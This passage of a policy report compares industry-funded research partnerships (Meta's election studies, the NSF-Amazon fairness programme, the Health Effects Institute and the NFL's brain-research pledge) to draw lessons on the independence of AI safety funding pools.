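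Meta had a good public reason to limit election misinformation, and there is no evidence that it did so to improve the experiment's results. But a company that controls the product can alter an experiment without changing the analysis. The outside critics could check the damage to the experiment only because Meta had already released another dataset.

### Votes for Trump and the statistical threshold

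The project's most contested number comes from the deactivation experiment. Allcott and colleagues scored a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026. The team explained that this would happen if 2.6% of Trump voters stayed home, or if 1.3% switched to Biden. Critics describe this drop as a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump.

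The uncorrected result had a p-value of 0.015. If leaving Facebook had no effect on votes, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 1.5% of the time. Many researchers consider a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

But the team tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms. With 16 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. The team therefore used q-values, which control the expected share of false positives among accepted results. This correction raised the figure for Trump votes to 0.076, above the team's limit of 0.05, so the result did not count as significant.

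Bak-Coleman and colleagues objected that research on Meta's products had applied different standards to benefits and harms. In an internal study of well-being, Meta had counted benefits as significant at p < 0.1. Its researchers had used the usual threshold of p < 0.05 to conclude that Facebook increased voter turnout. By either standard, the deactivation experiment would have found that Facebook affected how people voted.

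The researchers have a strong defence. They registered the correction publicly on 22 September 2020, before they had any results, and applied it to every test. The lead academics, not Meta, had the final say over the analysis plan. The researchers also mentioned the possible effect on votes in the paper's summary and wrote that it was large enough to matter in a close election. They had another reason to doubt the effect besides the threshold, because opinions of Trump barely moved, and from that small change they would have expected an effect on votes of only about 0.008.

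However, at least two other results that reflected badly on Facebook also had p-values below 0.05 but failed the strict rule after correction. One suggested that leaving Facebook slightly reduced hostility between the parties (p = 0.049, q = 0.189), and the other that it made people better at rejecting misinformation (p = 0.012, q = 0.132). This does not make the rule wrong, since looser standards let in more flukes. The complaint is more persuasive about the wider literature, where a company can choose one standard when it studies benefits on its own and accept a stricter one for harms.

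### The programme with Amazon

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds university research, opened a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon in 2019. Each planned to contribute about $10 million over three years. Amazon did not help select proposals, as NSF official Henry Kautz confirmed in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021).

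The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler objected in *Nature* to industry's role. AIwire (2019) quotes his argument that governments should use public distrust of technology companies as leverage to demand that the companies share data with "appropriately insulated, publicly-funded researchers". He also wanted strict limits on companies' participation in policy panels. The NSF responded by comparing the programme to others it ran.

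Government control of the awards is a good answer to the concern that Amazon would favour friendly researchers, but it does not fully answer Benkler's objection. According to Nextgov, the two sponsors steered the programme together, so Amazon may have influenced its scope even though it had no vote on proposals. A company can also pay for research on fairness without giving anyone access to its own systems.

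The programme funded 21 projects in its first two years, according to Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*, and 13 more in 2022. The subjects Amazon Science described for the 2022 projects differ in how much they could embarrass the company. Theoretical frameworks for algorithms are unlikely to embarrass any particular company. Work on the accessibility of speech recognition is more likely to embarrass Amazon, which sells the voice assistant Alexa, because a study of which speakers such systems fail to understand could reveal faults in it. But Amazon would also benefit from fixing those faults, and the executive who welcomed the awards worked on Alexa.

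Neither subject concerns Amazon's own conduct, whereas a study of its hiring software would. The NSF's reviewers might have supported such a study if someone had proposed it, so this is weak evidence that the programme avoided the topic. The programme is better evidence for the narrower claim that a large company was willing to pay about half the cost without choosing the recipients.

The National Science Foundation's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains that the budgets in the agency's list of awards include only the NSF's share, so they leave out what Amazon added. The NSF has since archived the programme.

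### Industry ties in social media research

Ties to companies are often hard to see in published research too. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It looked for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

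They found such ties in 49% of the papers, but a reader could identify them in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the authors should have disclosed. Collaboration was the most common kind of tie, so having one does not necessarily mean a company paid anyone.

Ties were concentrated in a small group. Only 21% of authors had any, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of all the years of funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie. About a third of the papers with academic editors went to an editor with a recent tie, and 30% of the reviewers who agreed to be named had one. If anonymous reviewers are similar, about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This estimate is shaky because it rests on only 82 named reviewers.

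Papers on how users share misinformation had more industry ties than average, while papers on how platforms and networks behave had fewer. A company would want this pattern if it preferred to study its users' choices rather than its own design. The study cannot establish whether companies changed researchers' interests or supported researchers whose interests already suited them (industrial selection). It also did not test whether the ties biased the results within a topic.

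The concentration of ties is the larger concern for a pool. A fund that recruits the most prominent experts as reviewers will probably recruit many with links to its members, even if the members never vote. AI research may depend less on company grants, at least by a narrower measure. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, found that 11% of papers at leading AI conferences acknowledged industry funding in 2020 and 9% did in 2022. They did not count past jobs or collaborations.

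### What access made possible

Meta's help allowed research that outsiders could not have done, because only the company could reorder people's feeds from the inside or count what 208 million users saw. Outsiders can pay people to leave Facebook, as Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two colleagues did with 2,897 participants before the 2018 midterm elections. When Allcott and Gentzkow led the 2020 deactivation study with Meta, they had 19,857 participants on Facebook alone, and the team could match them to the company's records of how they used it.

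The two experiments reached different conclusions about polarization. In 2018, leaving Facebook reduced disagreement between the parties on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. In 2020, the larger study ruled out a change of more than 0.04. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results differed because people encounter politics everywhere during a presidential election, or because of the choice of issues. Working with Facebook let them measure the effect more precisely, but during a period that may have been unusual.

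Because researchers needed access, Facebook also made decisions that a fund's grant rules do not cover. It decided when to deliver data, which experiments to allow, and how its product would work in the meantime. An AI developer would make similar decisions if an AI safety pool's grantees needed its unreleased models or chatbot usage records. The recent agreements between AI developers and outside assessors at least set out some of the limits in advance.

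Voluntary access to social media data has shrunk since these partnerships. Meta has closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow public posts, and as of September 2024 it had not updated the dataset on shared links since 2022. In a newer programme with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, Meta offered four laboratories data on teenagers' use of its platforms. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the researchers could not ask what content the teenagers had seen. Meta's own staff had already studied this and found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others.

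## Air pollution and brain injury research funded by industry and government

Two American partnerships have dealt with studies that could cost an industry sponsor a great deal of money, which the AI safety pools mostly have not. The Health Effects Institute researches air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers. In 2000 it confirmed two studies that industry had attacked, and published the result. The National Football League pledged $30 million for brain research in 2012, but then paid nothing towards a $16 million study led by one of its critics. Both partnerships combined public and private support, so comparing them may show which arrangements protect research that could hurt a sponsor.

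The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. Researchers can measure the air without a car company's permission, but they need a developer's permission to study its unreleased models. Vehicle makers had a legal duty to investigate the health effects of their emissions before they joined the institute, while AI developers had no similar duty when they set up the AI Safety Fund. The football league was a single donor, with no competitors in the partnership.

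### Who decides at the Health Effects Institute

The legal duty came from the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Relations between the EPA and the industry were poor. Greenbaum (2022), then the institute's president, described the research each side produced as "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to create a shared institute instead, which opened in 1980. Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor, chaired its board until 2001.

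Greenbaum's account of how the institute works separates the sponsors from the science in stages:

1. The EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on who sits on the board.
2. The board appoints a research committee and a review committee without asking the sponsors.
3. The research committee chooses studies through open competition. Sponsors can comment on the five-year plan that sets priorities, but they take no part in choosing or overseeing studies.
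4. The review committee, which is separate from the committee that chose the studies, examines the results and writes a commentary on each one.
5. The institute publishes all results, positive and negative, together with the commentary.

A sponsor therefore cannot stop a report at any point. A vehicle maker that dislikes a finding can pay less when the five-year plan comes up for renewal, but by then the finding is public. Sponsors keep some influence over the board and the priorities, so the rules protect individual studies better than they protect the agenda.

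The institute's charter limits how far sponsors can narrow that agenda. According to the EPA, the charter requires the institute to conduct and evaluate research on "the health effects of emissions from motor vehicles" and other pollutants, and to make the results public. Greenbaum listed studies of 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans that tested whether very low levels of pollution do harm. Evidence of harm at those levels supports tighter limits, so vehicle makers were helping to pay for research that could make their products more expensive.

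### Why industry demanded a reanalysis

In the 1990s two studies found that people died sooner in American cities with more fine particles in the air. These particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. The American Cancer Society's study followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities from 1982 to 1989, although it had fine-particle measurements for only 50 of them.

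The EPA relied partly on both studies when it set new national limits on fine particles in 1997. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists wanted other analysts to have the original data. Some critics suspected that the studies had not adequately allowed for smoking or lack of exercise. Others objected that the pollution measurements covered only one to nine years, too short a period for firm conclusions about long-term exposure.

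The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so they could not simply publish the data. Harvard and the Cancer Society instead asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis and gave it full access.

The institute took unusual care in choosing who would do the work. Its board appointed a panel of nine experts, excluding anyone who had been affiliated with either study. Thirteen teams from the United States, Canada and Europe applied. The panel checked the strongest for conflicts of interest, such as having worked closely with the original researchers, helped write the EPA's own review of the science, or designed research to support one side in the argument over the new limits. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

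Industry contributed to the project mainly in its early stages. Industry experts sat on an advisory board with people from government, universities and nongovernmental organisations, and the board commented on the draft analysis plan and the early progress of the analyses. The institute also presented the plan for public comment in April 1998. Critics could therefore ask for the tests they considered decisive before anyone knew the results, which made the results harder to reject later.

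### What the reanalysis found

Krewski's team first audited a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. It found a few errors, none of which materially changed the results. The table gives the relative risk of death in the most polluted city compared with the least polluted. A value of 1.26 means the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city.

| Study | Difference in fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Original risk | Risk in the reanalysis |
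|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 18.6 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 24.5 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

Both estimates went up slightly. The two studies' results differ more than the table suggests, because the Cancer Society's cities covered a wider range of pollution. If risk rises by the same proportion with each microgram, the reanalysis implies about 14% more deaths for every 10 micrograms in the Six Cities data and about 7% more in the Cancer Society data.

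The team then tested whether other factors could explain the association, such as the lack of exercise that critics had blamed. It added data that the original researchers had collected but not used, including physical activity, lung function and marital status, and the results barely changed.

Other tests weakened the findings without overturning them. When the team accounted for the general fall in pollution during the Six Cities Study, the association between pollution and deaths dropped substantially but remained statistically significant. Neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and death rates, so they are not fully independent evidence. Correcting for this reduced the estimated effect of fine particles in the Cancer Society data. So did accounting for sulphur dioxide, a gas that also comes from burning fuel and was itself associated with deaths. Krewski's team concluded that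 more than one pollutant might be responsible.

The institute published all of this, along with its reviewers' warning that no single study of this kind can prove cause and effect. The reviewers also thought the correction for neighbouring cities might have gone too far. Companies looking for reasons to doubt the EPA's limits and environmental groups looking for reasons to defend them could both find some in the report.

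### The effect on regulation

The reanalysis came three years after the 1997 limits, so it could not have caused them. The institute timed it for the EPA's next review, which it expected to influence standards in 2002. The result made it much harder to argue that the agency had relied on faulty calculations.

It is less clear how much the reanalysis affected later rules. DieselNet, an information service on engine emissions, stresses how important the original Cancer Society study was in regulation and describes a longer version with 18 years of follow-up, which the institute published in 2009. The EPA has since tightened its limits on fine particles, but by then it had much more research to draw on. The safest conclusion is that the reanalysis helped the existing limits survive a serious challenge.

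### Whether the shared funding made people believe it

Defenders of pooled funds say that a coalition has more legitimacy than a single funder. The reanalysis is a rare chance to test this. If the EPA had paid for it alone, industry could have dismissed the result as a regulator confirming its own evidence, and few environmental groups would have believed an opposite result paid for by vehicle makers alone. Joint funding gave each side some reason to accept the institute's research.

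The institute's result was more credible because its sponsors had opposing interests and no vote on studies. Where members of a fund have a veto, opposing interests make it more likely that studies will be blocked.

The Health Effects Institute writes in its *HEI Annual Report 2025* that the reanalysis "was applauded as a landmark independent review". This is the institute's opinion of its own work, and the dispute continued after 2000. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes how Congress and even the EPA aggressively scrutinized the Six Cities Study on the grounds that it was "secret science". In 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the EPA for the Cancer Society's data, and the society refused to hand them over.

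Shared funding seems to have settled whether the original researchers calculated correctly, but not whether outsiders should be able to check for themselves. The institute partly addressed the second question by giving a neutral team the confidential records, which was probably as much as it could do without breaking the promise to participants. Critics who did not trust the institute still had to take its word for what the records contained.

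The reanalysis also can't show how much of its credibility came from shared funding and how much from good procedure. Open competition, a public plan and an independent review would have made a single foundation's report more believable too, and a coalition without those protections might have had little authority, even with many famous members.

### How hard a test it was

The reanalysis was a less demanding test of the institute's independence than it first appears. Harvard Magazine points out that the Six Cities findings would be costly to operators of fossil-fuel power plants. Vehicle makers also stood to lose, because engines emit fine particles, but they were perhaps not the main industry at risk.

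Industry also wanted the study because it hoped for a different answer, so no sponsor had a reason to stop it at the start. As with tests of AI models, members could agree to the research because they did not know how it would turn out. The institute had not chosen on its own to investigate its sponsors, and other funders had paid for the original studies.

Its newer programme on oil and gas, HEI Energy, is a second case. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and the oil services company Halliburton, alongside the EPA and a private foundation. In 2025 the programme published a study by Meredith Franklin of the University of Toronto, who found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around the study sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. Another study suggested that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps to limit harmful exposure.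 That finding is welcome to regulators and, to a lesser extent, to companies that already follow the rule.

Some of the institute's weaknesses come from its design. Its five-year plan is supposed to respond to sponsors' needs, which could lead it toward questions that sponsors find useful. It also takes no position on policy, so it will not tell the EPA to tighten a limit even when its own studies support doing so. The institute reasons that if it took a position, its later findings might look like support for that position. The rule protects its reputation, but it also means that vehicle makers never have to fund advocacy against themselves. An AI safety fund with the same rule would disappoint critics who want such funds to support campaigns as well as research.

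### The institute's money in 2025 and 2026

The institute has long described its support as balanced between the EPA and vehicle makers. Its accounts for fiscal years ending in June show that the balance has changed.

| Source of income | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
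| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Other | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |

The EPA still supplied more than half of the Health Effects Institute's income in 2025, but most of that money was for the energy programme. Its grants for the institute's original work fell by almost half. These grants were once much larger. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018) describes an award of $25 million for 2015–2020, or about $5 million a year. The fall may only mean that another five-year grant was running out, but the institute's annual report does not explain it.

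The institute spent $2.5 million more than it received that year, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million, enough for four and a half months of spending. Donors had restricted the use of almost two-thirds of those assets.

The outlook at the EPA was worse. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reported a White House proposal to cut the agency's air quality research by 65%, from $96 million to $33 million. In February 2026 the EPA told Congress it intended to close its Office of Research and Development. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* page lists that office first among the EPA offices that support the institute. A letter published by NEHA (2026), an association of environmental health professionals, urged Congress to reject the closure and argued that the latest spending law forbade it.

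The EPA and the industry founded the institute because neither trusted the other's science. Forty-five years later, the vehicle makers were still paying, but government funding had become unreliable. Under its rules, the institute can stop a sponsor from suppressing a study but can't make the sponsor renew its grant.

### The football league's $30 million

The National Football League, the main professional league in American football, had good reason to fear research on chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE). Experts link this brain disease to repeated blows to the head, and doctors can diagnose it only after death. The science news site Labroots (2016) reports that researchers had found CTE in 96% of the league's players who donated their brains, although players with symptoms were probably more likely to donate.

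The league was willing to pay for research on CTE, the disease that threatened it most. In 2012 it pledged $30 million to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a nonprofit that raises private money for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The league called the gift unrestricted, and its commissioner, Roger Goodell, said the NIH would decide how to spend it. 6abc's *GOP seeks review of claims NFL tried to sway concussion study* reports that the first $12 million went to two groups in 2013 to identify the defining features of CTE.

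The trouble began with a study that aimed to detect CTE in living people. The NIH chose a team led by Robert Stern, a professor of neurology and neurosurgery at Boston University. Stern had once said Goodell inherited a "cover-up" from the previous commissioner. In 2014 he filed a 61-page declaration against the league's settlement with thousands of former players, arguing that it would deny compensation to some of the most severely disabled players.

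WFSU's *$16 Million Awarded To Brain Researchers, But NFL Is Contributing Nothing* (2015) reports that unnamed sources told the sports network ESPN that the league had questioned Stern's objectivity and used a veto to avoid paying. The proposal had already passed the NIH's normal review and a separate evaluation by a dozen senior experts. In December 2015 the NIH announced that it would pay the full $16 million itself.

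### What Congress found and how the league replied

Democratic staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee concluded in an official 2016 report that the league had improperly tried to influence the NIH. They also found that the foundation had failed as an intermediary, whose role was to keep the donor at a distance from the scientists. Republicans asked for a review of these findings and the Democrats stood by them, so the report remains one party's account.

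The league did not deny raising concerns. In a reply quoted by Labroots, it said its concerns were about the nature of the study and possible conflicts of interest, and that it had raised them through the appropriate channels. It also complained that the investigators had accused doctors on its medical committee without speaking to them. Earlier, a spokesman had said the league "did not pull any funding" and that the NIH made its own decisions.

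Whether the league had a veto is still disputed. Walter Koroshetz, who directed the NIH's institute for neurological disorders, confirmed that the league could veto projects paid for with its gift. The foundation said the league had no veto over the NIH's funding decisions. Both statements could be true if the league could not stop the NIH from supporting a study but could refuse to let its own money pay for it. However, the foundation also said the league had no control over how the grant money was used, which is hard to reconcile with Koroshetz's account.

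The league's concern about Stern had some basis. A scientist who has opposed a company in court may find it hard to be neutral about that company, and the Health Effects Institute considered similar conflicts when it chose its reanalysis team. But an institute that excluded all past critics would lose some of the people most likely to look for harm. The NIH's experts had examined the proposal and still supported it, and the league was poorly placed to overrule them because it had far more at stake than they did.

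The foundation gave a kinder account, saying that the league had been willing to contribute, and that the NIH had preferred to pay the full cost of Stern's study itself and use the league's money for a second study of CTE. The NIH would invite proposals early in 2016, which would double its support for this research.

### Where the unspent money went

The league's money never paid for a second study on the scale of Stern's, which cost almost exactly as much as the $16 million left unspent. WGBH's *NFL, NIH End Partnership For Concussion Research With $16M Unspent* (2017) reports that the NIH let the agreement expire in August 2017 and had no research plans for the remaining money.

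The NFL later announced where the remaining $16.3 million would go:

- $7.65 million to a Defense Department programme on concussion, with the league's first contribution going to a study of cadets at military academies and later ones to its work on college athletes.
- $7.65 million to TRACK-TBI, an NIH-funded study of patients with head injuries at 18 sites.
- $2.25 million to the National Institute on Aging, a part of the NIH, for any research on dementia and cognitive function. This sum included money that the foundation already held.

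The league kept its promise to spend $30 million on brain research. All three recipients had substantial government funding, and the league described the projects as peer-reviewed. But none of the projects was mainly about CTE in former professional players. The change resembles how other industries have funded sound research on neighbouring subjects. The league could reply that concussion in young people is a serious problem and that it had already spent $12 million on CTE.

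The NIH's decision to pay saved Stern's study, but unless Congress gave the agency extra money for it, that left $16 million less for other research. The league's objection therefore shifted the study's cost to taxpayers more than it limited what was known about CTE.

### Which differences could explain the outcomes

The Health Effects Institute shows that an industry can help fund research for decades even when the findings hurt it. The league's gift shows that a donor may not pay for a critic's work, despite the involvement of a famous public agency and a promise of no strings. Neither case shows how often such partnerships succeed, because both became well known through unusually bitter disputes.

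| Possible explanation | Health Effects Institute | Football league's partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Funds committed in advance | Multi-year EPA awards and a five-year plan | $30 million pledged, but paid out project by project |
| Sponsors kept away from selection | Yes, though they influence priorities | Reviewers chose, but the league objected before paying |
| Public partner able to pay alone | Not tested in the reanalysis | Yes, and it did |
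| Mandate that names the harm | Health effects of vehicle emissions | Research on CTE and other brain injuries |

Advance commitment of money is less of a difference between the cases than it seems. The league had pledged the full $30 million three years before the dispute, but the pledge did not help. Even some money that the foundation already held went to a different purpose at the league's request. A gift that the league could not redirect after making it might have helped. The cases are consistent with this idea but can't prove it, since a donor that had to give up all control might have given much less.

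Separating sponsors from the selection of projects has the strongest support, because the dispute arose from the lack of that separation. The NIH's reviewers chose Stern freely, but the league could still object before payment. At the Health Effects Institute, the research committee chooses studies and the institute pays for them from its general budget, so a vehicle maker cannot withhold money from a particular study. This suggests that independent reviewers are not enough for an AI fund if each member can later decide which projects its own money will support. It also makes the Frontier Model Forum's direct management of the AI Safety Fund since 2025 more of a concern, though nobody has shown that the Forum has blocked a grant.

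A public partner has the most obvious value, but that value is also the hardest to generalise. Stern's study went ahead because the NIH could find $16 million elsewhere, whereas a small foundation might have had to drop it. But a government can lose interest too, as the EPA's recent plans show, and a donor can refuse more easily when its partner can always pay.

In practice, both partnerships had a mandate that named the harm, so the mandate explains little of the difference. The league had already paid for research on CTE and objected only to a study led by Stern. A mandate may still matter earlier, by keeping an uncomfortable subject within a fund's scope. The law also required the vehicle makers to study the health effects of their emissions. If they had left the institute, they would still have had to do this, probably at greater expense and with less chance of being believed. That pressure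 may have done more to keep them paying than any of the institute's rules, and neither case can rule this out.
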